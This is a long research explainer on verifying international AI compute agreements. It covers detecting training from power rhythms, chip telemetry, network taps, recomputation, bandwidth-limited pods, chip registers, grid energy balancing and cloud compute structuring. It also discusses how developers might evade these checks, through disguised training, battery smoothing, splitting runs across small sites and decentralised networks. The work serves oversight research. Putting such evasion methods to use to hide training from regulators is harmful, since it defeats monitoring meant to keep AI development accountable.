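| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, like Grok 4 | 97,000 | 97 MW | Yes | Yes |

A site that could train a model covered by the AI Act might therefore be too small for satellites to identify, even if nobody tried to spread the work or hide the building. The European rule depends on developers declaring their models, and on other evidence if they don't. backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements, which often assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to matter. The severity depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and Anthropic hasn't published compute figures for individual models.

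## Can an outsider tell whether a known data centre is training or serving?

A data centre's buildings and cooling equipment look the same whether the chips inside are training a model or answering users. Its power use is a better clue, because training and serving draw electricity in different patterns.

### The rhythm of training

The chips in ordinary synchronous training compute and wait together, so the whole site's power draw dips with every step. Mughees and colleagues report that it can fall from near full load towards the idle level of 20% to 25% within seconds, and recover just as quickly.

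When a data centre serves users, requests arrive at irregular times and need different amounts of work, so fluctuations in the power draw of many replicas partly cancel out. The combined fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of replicas, so 100 independent replicas fluctuate about ten times as much as one. If 100 groups of chips all pause at the same moment to exchange gradients during training, the combined dip is 100 times as large as for one group.

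Over hours and days, however, power draw varies more for serving than for training, because only serving follows users' daily and weekly habits. Even infrequent meter readings would show this pattern, but it is weaker evidence because an operator can fill the quiet hours with non-urgent work.

### A meter at the site's power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect the rhythm of training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. Each training step in the simulation lasts roughly one second. The chips compute for 55% to 80% of that time and draw about 30% less power while they communicate. One large job uses 90% of the site's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the large job as training or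 inference.

The rhythm isn't perfectly regular, because a slow chip, overheating or a congested network can change the length of a step for minutes or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, which follows a signal as its frequency drifts:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
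3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.
4. Report training if the score exceeds a threshold.

The score is

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) / number of frames

Random noise can be strong at some frequency at any moment, but it rarely stays near the same frequency for five minutes, so the penalty keeps its score low.

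The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of windows. It detected every case when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of cases when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% with that much drift.

A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, or averaging over a full second, detection fell to about a third. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings per second.

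A false-alarm rate of 1% still means about three false alarms a day at every site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows. For each one they calculate p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and multiply the results:

evidence = product of 1 / (2√p) over all windows so far

An average window without training has a p-value of 0.5 and multiplies the evidence by 0.7. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies it by 35. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 1,000, so two such windows in a row are enough to trigger it, and a clear case takes ten minutes to detect. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the alarm went off three times. Kimpson and colleagues also tested disguised training. Over a day, they still caught at least 87% of such runs, and the disguise made training much more costly.

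### How well would this work at a real site?

The simulated training follows a model that Ko and Zhu, who study power-grid stability, built from published measurements. They could not check the model in detail because companies keep facility-wide measurements secret. Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real readings.

The assumed step length is a bigger problem. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest training runs, as it did in DeepSeek-V3's. That is 0.05 cycles per second, far below the range the detector searches. At the other extreme, Mughees and colleagues describe communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. If every duration in the method were 20 times as long, the five-minute window would become 100 minutes, still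 short compared with a training run of several months. But slow changes in cooling or user demand might then interfere, and nobody has tested this.

Batteries and other storage can also hide the rhythm of training in a site's power use. Some operators install them to protect the grid from sudden swings, and enough storage would make the site's load look flat from outside. The verifier would then have to measure power between the storage and the chips, or at the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

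Some work other than training has a similar rhythm, such as a group of servers that only processes prompts under constant load, or a model working through a large batch of documents overnight. The hardware can also cause a rhythm. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that came from the chip's power management. They suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect a site but doesn't prove that it is training a model.

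### Measurements at the chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other workloads. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and was right 97% of the time for models that were new to it.

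The clearest sign of training was a drop in power draw while the chip updated the parameters. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip draws less power than it does during the forward and backward passes. Inference doesn't include this update. The drop comes from the chip's own work, so it doesn't depend on the chip waiting for other chips.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a program that detects training from readings NVIDIA's chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with some runs using eight GPUs together. The program classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly, although almost a third of the runs were disguised training. It made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs if it had been trained on data from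 the same type of GPU. When the most difficult disguises were new to the program, it detected as little as 43% of the training.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly reported training in 3% of the windows that contained none. If 100,000 chips were serving users, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. A monitor would therefore have to combine results from many chips or over a longer time.

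*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the verifier records the chip's current during that work, and a program later flags any current that looks different. On one H200 running a very small model, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, usually within seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

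The recording also has to be complete. When Kimpson left out periods when the chip was idle, the program raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle. A corrupted recording is worse, because the program can then miss training without any sign that something is wrong. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

| Measurement | Readings per second | Tested on | What the operator has to allow |
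|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the whole site | At least 2 | Simulated data | A sealed meter on the power supply |
| Current of each chip, with a probe | 200,000 to 10 million | One H200 | Access to the cables of every monitored chip |
| The chip's own readings | 1 | Nine types of GPU, up to eight at once | A way of reading them that the operator can't tamper with |

The chip's own readings are the easiest to collect but the hardest to trust, because they pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say that the hardware would have to protect and sign the readings, and that the verifier would need proof that nobody has changed the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that remain useful when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. So far, these signals are statistical signs that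 a GPU is busy.

A probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably have to monitor it on site all the time.

### Measuring the traffic between chips

Training and serving differ far more in the data they exchange than in the power they draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in groups of 128 H100s. At 16 bits for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, the gradient is about 812 gigabytes. Each group has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. If the same group served users, it could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

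A verifier could look for this difference with network taps, devices that copy data from a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording a random sample of the data that racks, servers or even single chips send each other. Trusted computers would then check whether the sample fits the work the operator declared.

The operator would have to give access to its cables and describe its work. It would also need assurance that the taps don't leak its models or its users' data. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides can inspect, and limits on what the devices can send out.

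The cost of network taps depends on where they are placed. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates it at less than 0.01% of the cost of a data centre for the links to the outside world, and roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for the links inside. For a $30 billion site, about the price of a gigawatt of AI computing, that is under $3 million for the outer links and $60 million to $450 million for the inner ones. Gradients that stay within the site travel only over the inner links, which carry so much data that the taps could record only samples.

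Taps on the outer links are still useful for later audits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes that the taps compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving the cluster. An auditor could later ask for the original data and use the hash to check that the operator hasn't altered it.

None of these methods is ready for use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues list the taps, the analysis of the tapped data and the trusted computers as unsolved engineering problems.

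### Recomputing samples of declared work

The operator can also keep a detailed record of what its chips do, and a verifier can rerun randomly chosen pieces of it. For training, Scher and Thiergart propose that the record include saved versions of the model, the data, the settings and the random numbers. If the results match the record closely enough, the operator has probably done the work it declared.

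The verifier doesn't have to repeat much. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a system for existing data centres that relies on this kind of sampling. The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so it can't adjust them afterwards. The system would combine the records with network taps and is meant to trace each forward pass to the hardware it ran on and the time it ran.

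Prime Intellect checked INTELLECT-2's volunteers in a similar way, but a check between rival governments is much harder because it needs a computing centre that both sides trust with the operator's code and model. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of that code and model to that of the location of nuclear weapons. They expect most of the methods they describe to take years to develop. Baker and colleagues add that operators might be able to fake records that pass a simple rerun, so the verifier would need further tests.

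Recomputation also shows only that the declared work took place. To rule out other work, the verifier has to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the site's capacity. Power readings could help with this, since

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same power reading can correspond to very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these differences on A100s. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster in low-precision formats than in the declared one. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions,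 the figure fell to 5.9%.

At the largest sites, a small percentage of unexplained computing can be enough for a major training run. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and 5.9% of its peak capacity over 100 days is about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what xAI used to train Grok 4. The 5.9% bound is cautious, and an operator might not be able to hide that much in practice.

### Allowing inference but not large-scale pretraining

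A more direct method is to restrict the network so that it can carry users' requests but not gradients. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of chips called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside it. In their example, each pod has 128 H100s.

| Traffic in and out of one pod | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary pretraining | 131 GB/s |
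| The same with 10,000 times less communication | 13 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Tokens in text inference | 85 KB/s |

The second row allows for low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods synchronise a hundred times less often and send a hundredth of the data each time. This 10,000-fold cut in traffic is a cautious assumption, since Streaming DiLoCo achieved a cut of about 400-fold. Even under their assumption, the limit would make training about a hundred times slower.

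The limit would also make serving harder. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need periodic faster access, for example every 48 hours. Images and video might not fit through the link. Coding agents have also changed what text inference needs. In SemiAnalysis's recordings, a typical request had 88,000 tokens of input, which would use the pod's entire bandwidth for 1.5 seconds unless the agent sent only the new part. Moving that conversation's cache of about 3 gigabytes to another pod would take nearly seven hours, so prefill and generation would have to happen in the same pod.

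The limit doesn't prevent training inside a pod either, and pods become more powerful with each generation of chips. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has roughly the computing power of 640 H100s, five times that of the pod in the example. On its own, it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about ten months. Regulators would have to reduce the number of chips per pod as chips improve, but large models need big groups of chips to run efficiently.

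The operator would have to slow down its network, let inspectors look for hidden connections and accept security cameras, but in exchange it could keep its code secret. Scher and Thiergart think these measures could be ready in less than two years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, five of eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements include limits on bandwidth or delay, while only three include recomputation.

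*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete prototype of a bandwidth limit on AI GPUs, which the institute tested with both permitted and prohibited work. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a similar limit around each rack of 72 GB200 chips, averaged over a minute or an hour. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a more flexible version, which caps the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth instead of fixing the pods in advance.

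### Rollouts and training across several sites

All these methods work best for detecting pretraining. A site that only generates rollouts for reinforcement learning would lack the regular gradient exchanges and would look much like one that serves users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an article on the Alignment Forum, argues that current prototypes for verifying inference are loose enough that rollouts could pass as ordinary serving.

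Bandwidth limits would at least slow such training down. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the 27 gigabytes of changed parameters from a single update would take 60 hours to enter a pod at the proposed limit. But according to the article, developers could probably find ways around such obstacles. Scher and Thiergart concede that their limits might do little if most of the computing in training went into generating synthetic data.

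A power meter at each site should be able to detect low-communication training across several sites. With DiLoCo, the chips within each site still synchronise at every step, so the site's power draw should have the same rhythm as if it were training alone. The meters would not show that the sites were working on the same model, so the verifier would need network data or the operator's records to add up their computing. The regulator would also have to know about a site to meter it. Kimpson and colleagues did not test training that also gives up step-by-step synchronisation within a site.

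## Would monitoring still work if a run were split among many small sites?

A regulator can put a meter on a data centre only if it knows where the data centre is. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers could use distributed training to do frontier-scale runs on sites that escape registration, though splitting a run takes extra computation. To counter this, Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

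### A limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a treaty with limits of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

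To enforce this, the draft would regulate every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips is well above the limit. Owners could keep regulated chips, but only in declared facilities where inspectors monitor their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

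Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 H100s to fit the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower threshold would cover more clusters, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

The draft also counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange more than 25 Gb/s in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". President Biden's executive order assessed each data centre separately, whereas under this definition several small sites that train one model are legally a single cluster, however far apart they are. An inspector who finds one of these sites still has to show that it is linked to the others. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, adds that nobody can enforce the bandwidth condition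 when the chips are sold.

The draft is only a proposal. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses and say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### Why limit memory?

Limits on bandwidth do little against low-communication training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Al Ramiah and colleagues that such limits are "increasingly questionable", since developers can now train large models with a hundredth of the bandwidth between machines.

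Memory is a better target because every site in a DiLoCo run needs a complete copy of the model. At the common rate of 16 bytes per parameter,

largest model = 1,280 gigabytes / 16 bytes = 80 billion parameters

DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes, more than eight times the limit. The limit especially restricts mixture-of-experts models, because every site has to store all the experts.

The exact figure depends on the training set-up. The limit doesn't make a large run impossible. Parshall explains that a developer restricted to a smaller model can train it on more data to reach the same performance. The extra computation requires more chips or more time, which gives a regulator a better chance of noticing the run.

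### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided the work of enforcing them into three tasks:

1. Prevent known sites from breaking the rules.
2. Make sure that all new chips go to known sites.
3. Find the existing chips that are somewhere else.

They then asked whether each task gets harder as a violation requires less compute. Controlling known sites becomes more expensive because there are more of them, but it remains possible because inspectors monitor the chips individually and can have a site switched off if the monitoring isn't good enough. Tracking new chips also remains possible, because so few companies can make them, and governments could halt production as a last resort. If simpler chips were enough for a violation, somebody might build a secret factory, but it would still be easier to find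 than the small sites using its chips.

If a run were split among many small sites, the search for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 can be cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. There would also be more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They write that if the search fails, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

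This problem gets worse every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 100 a little over four years from now. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, including research on distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

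Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether enforcement is technically possible. They left out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics cards and what governments would do after discovering a violation.

### A register of chips

Hidden chips are easier to find if governments start tracking new chips early, because the hidden stock then stops growing. Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and network connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

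Monitors would track new chips through production, packaging, assembly and sale until somebody installed them in a declared facility. A factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. With these records, a regulator could notice that chips were missing without knowing what kind of building they were in.

Chips that companies have already sold are the weak point. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Untracked chips lose their value because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, but the draft doesn't require a register of every chip. For small sales, it asks countries only to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is assembling a new cluster, and small purchases are what matter when a run is split among small sites.

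Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Finding clusters down to the limit of 16 would take two years. The table gives their ratings of the main methods countries could use to check on each other.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
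| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No use | No use |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Very useful | No use | No use | No use |

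They are less confident about some of these methods when a government searches its own territory. In that case, they rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful at every size, and supply-chain records as only somewhat useful for the two smallest sizes.

### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, disagrees with the last row of the table and argues that electricity records can reveal even a site with 16 chips. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds roughly 60%, bringing the total to about 26 kilowatts. That is about as much as 20 average American households use, and a training site draws it day and night. A private home would probably need a second air-conditioning unit running all year, so the search can focus on the roughly 21 million commercial and industrial meters in the US.

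Two figures narrow it further. The first is the average load. Of 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, only about 943,000 average more than 25 kilowatts. The second is

load factor = average load / peak load

Most businesses close at night, so their load factor is typically around 0.5, whereas a site that trains around the clock comes close to 1. Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts and found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would need a closer look. This estimate is rough because the measured buildings were mostly at universities and public institutions.

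Utilities already have much of the data. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters that record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes. Parshall leaves aside the privacy questions raised by access to these records, though American law gives businesses less privacy protection than homes.

Load records don't help if a site bypasses its meter, but utilities have another method for that, called energy balancing. They measure the power flowing into a branch of the grid and compare it with what their customers' meters record:

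unexplained load = power entering the branch − power at customers' meters − losses in the lines

Parshall tried this with data from the California Institute of Technology's campus. The unexplained part normally fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt load would stand out when it was switched on, even during the day. No comparable data were available from a public utility's lines, where the meters and customers are different. Energy balancing also can't find a site that pays for all its electricity, because its consumption appears in both measurements and cancels out.

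Parshall also looked for the rhythm of training in measurements from the grid, as Kimpson and colleagues did for a single data centre. Parshall's grid method is much further from practical use. The background changes from hour to hour, and a standard statistical test gave hundreds of times as many false alarms as it should have. Even one false alarm a day on each of the country's 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, would add up to six million a month.

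### How many inspections would it take?

A site that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user may not stand out in the records, so inspectors would have to visit some buildings at random. Parshall assumes they would have to consider every business that uses at least five times as much electricity as the site they are looking for. For a 16-chip site, that leaves about 235,000 places in the United States.

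The inspectors don't have to visit them all, because finding one site is enough to expose the run. The number of visits they need is

inspections = places × [1 − (1 − goal)^(1/sites)] / chance that a visit succeeds

where the goal is the desired probability of finding at least one site. If a run used 100 sites and every visit to one of them succeeded, about 6,900 inspections would give a 95% chance. With only ten sites, the inspectors would need almost nine times as many.

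Large runs are therefore easier to catch than small ones. The table gives Parshall's estimates for inspectors who don't know how large the sites are and have two years to find one.

| Training run | Inspections a year for a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 800 | 1,200 |

For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspects about 30,000 workplaces a year. Parshall concludes that the programme would be manageable in many scenarios, though not perfect.

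The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Every visit to a hidden site succeeds. If only half did, the first figure in the table would rise to about 97,000. If a site is so well hidden that one inspector misses it, the next one may miss it too.
- The run lasts up to two years. This is plausible only if an agreement has slowed progress in chips and algorithms, because otherwise such a long run wouldn't be worthwhile.
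- The sites get their power from the grid, and the regulator can trust the utilities' measurements. A government checking on a rival couldn't take this for granted.
- Inspectors check declared data centres separately.

More efficient chips would also make a site harder to find. A bigger problem is that the smallest run in the table is ten times as large as the draft agreement allows. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would need so few sites that random visits would seldom find one, and the regulator would have to rely on chip records and informants. Random inspections would also work much less well for some of the runs covered by Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

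Discovering one site doesn't automatically stop the run, since newer versions of DiLoCo can continue without it. The discovery has to lead investigators to the other sites, or the risk of discovery has to deter the developer from starting. By Parshall's reasoning, breaking the rules is worthwhile only if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of being caught therefore deters a developer only if the gain is less than 19 times the penalty. A developer who expects a frontier model to be worth more than that might still take the risk.

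### What utilities have found so far

Utilities have long looked for hidden loads, mostly cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this involved about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to a 16-chip training site. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared their readings with measurements from about 9,000 points on its grid, a method called energy balancing. Theft fell by more than 80%, but energy balancing can't account for most of that drop, because theft had been declining since 2012 and the utility introduced balancing across its feeder lines only in 2015.

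Other utilities have looked for much smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses, which led to a court case. Chelan County in Washington State had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018.

China's experience with Bitcoin mining is less encouraging. Mines closely resemble training sites because both consist of chips that use a lot of power and that their owners can spread over many buildings. After the government cracked down on mining in 2021, the country's measured share of world mining fell to almost nothing in August but was back at 22.3% in September. Researchers at Cambridge took this as a sign of significant underground activity.

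Most of the successful cases involved theft, or people running a business on a household tariff, so the utilities had a financial reason to investigate. They would have no such reason to investigate a training site that paid its bills, and would probably look for one only if a regulator asked them to. Most details of these cases come from the paper's appendices, which Parshall says were produced by AI.

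### Runs split among cloud accounts

A developer can split a run without owning any sites by renting chips from several cloud companies. If each contract stays below a reporting threshold, none of the companies has to report it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large payment into small ones to avoid the attention of money-laundering investigators.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies to detect runs that have been split up. The companies would verify their customers' identities and record each job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. They would classify a job as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three figures, and as possible training if it exceeds only some of them. The threshold for total operations has to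 be far below the legal one, for example 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁶, because several smaller jobs may belong to one run.

The system would then add up jobs that may be part of the same training run. These are a customer's successive jobs, since each may continue training the model that the last one produced, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data. If the total is above the limit, an inspector would take a closer look. Companies would share the results with each other or with a central body, using customer numbers instead of names to protect privacy.

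Even with low-communication methods, data exchange between sites is a strong clue that a run has been split. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would still move about 1,600 terabytes in and out of each site over the run. Seferis and Fist point out that ordinary training should exchange no data outside its site, and that the transfers in a split run would come at regular intervals. They acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently.

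The proposal is supported only by argument, without tests on real cloud data. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that all of them take part, including those in rival countries. It also depends on reliable identity checks, because the system begins by grouping jobs by customer. Its evidence on decentralised training dates from 2024, and the largest experiments it cites trained models with about 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since shown that the methods work for a model about 72 times as large.

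In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found that work on checking identities and monitoring cloud jobs was progressing too slowly, and that parallel jobs would be hard to link unless companies shared information. Even a complete monitoring system would cover only rented chips.

### People who might talk

Splitting a run among many sites makes each site harder to detect, but it also increases the number of people who know about the run. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year. Electricians, internet providers and building staff may also notice unusual equipment.

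Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. The draft agreement adds incentives and confidential channels for reporting. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because governments would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. That argument doesn't apply to an ordinary national law, which could pass without that concern.

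British figures on electricity theft suggest that human sources can be important. In 2013, five suppliers got 8% of their leads from data analysis, compared with 26% from meter readers and 24% from tip-offs, the police and other sources. Smart meters have since made data analysis more powerful, but they can't show what a building is being used for.

### Who could switch off a decentralised run?

Decentralised projects such as INTELLECT-1 have recruited their participants openly, so a regulator would have little trouble finding them. Stopping one could be harder.

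When a single company trains a model at twenty sites, a government can order the company to stop. Kryś and colleagues worry about a future network in which the participants' computers coordinate the work, check each other's contributions cryptographically and merge their updates without a central server. Shutting down one participant would achieve very little, because the others would carry on and a replacement could get everything it needed from them. The same design could also run the finished model, so there might be no single place to switch that off either.

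When the paper was written, no project had removed every central point of control. INTELLECT-2 depended on a trusted cluster for its parameter updates, and a government could have stopped the run there. A regulator can still act on the central server or coordinating organisation in designs that have one.

Kryś and colleagues also expect decentralised training to help more people develop capable models, especially if companies stop publishing their models' parameters. Epoch AI sees the shortage of chips outside the big companies as the main limit for now. Kryś and colleagues agree that large companies will probably stay ahead, since they can adopt any improvement in decentralised training too. Low-communication methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need, so export controls remain relevant.

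The largest decentralised runs use about a thousandth as much computation as frontier runs, so they are unlikely to produce the best models, but they may eventually produce dangerous ones. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a decentralised run of that size could match today's frontier in a little over six years, even if the networks didn't grow.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the internet governance scholar Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure. Mueller considers such control unrealistic at best. This objection is more convincing for ordinary computers than for specialised AI chips, which still come from a handful of factories.

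Supporters of decentralised training see the lack of central control as an advantage. They want communities to own capable models collectively, so that people don't depend on a few large companies. Kryś and colleagues add that hospitals, businesses or individuals might allow training on private data if the data never had to leave their machines. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve.

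The draft agreement would allow few such projects. Its definition of a cluster includes all chips that work together, so a volunteer network with more than 16 H100-equivalents would be illegal even if it operated openly and each member owned a single chip. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the agreement's powers, but they consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligent AI. Rules based on total training compute restrict small projects less. Covenant-72B, for example, used only a twentieth of the European threshold. Under the draft agreement, a run of that size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility, and a decentralised run has no such facility.

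## Is spread-out inference harder to monitor than a large training run?

A government that monitors AI computing may want to know whether the capacity exists, who controls it, which model runs on it and what people use it for. How easily it can find out depends partly on who runs the model. OpenAI leaves far more traces when serving its customers than an unknown individual does when running a downloaded model on a rented server.

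| What the monitor wants to know | Large training run | Inference by a large AI company | Inference with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the capacity exist? | Usually visible above about 10 megawatts | Mostly visible, as much of it is on very large sites | Often hidden, since one or two servers can be enough |
| Who controls it? | A few chip owners and the developers who rent from them | The same companies | Anyone who can buy or rent a server |
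| Which model runs on it? | The developer knows, but the model is unfinished | The company's records name the model | Only the operator knows |
| What is it used for? | Making a model whose abilities nobody can fully test yet | The company can check its logs, if it keeps them | Only the operator knows |

### Who has the capacity?

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures include research and training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation worldwide at about 16 million, assuming new chips take three months to install. The five developers therefore used a little under 40% of that total. Smaller developers, companies that serve open-weight models and other kinds of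 AI, such as recommendation systems, probably used much of the rest.

Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than its use, so a regulator could reach most of the hardware through the five largest owners, but could not reach most of the world's inference through the five leading developers. Use may become more concentrated, though. Epoch AI calculates, in what it calls a naive illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have about 80% of the world's AI computing within five years if they started with a fifth and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled.

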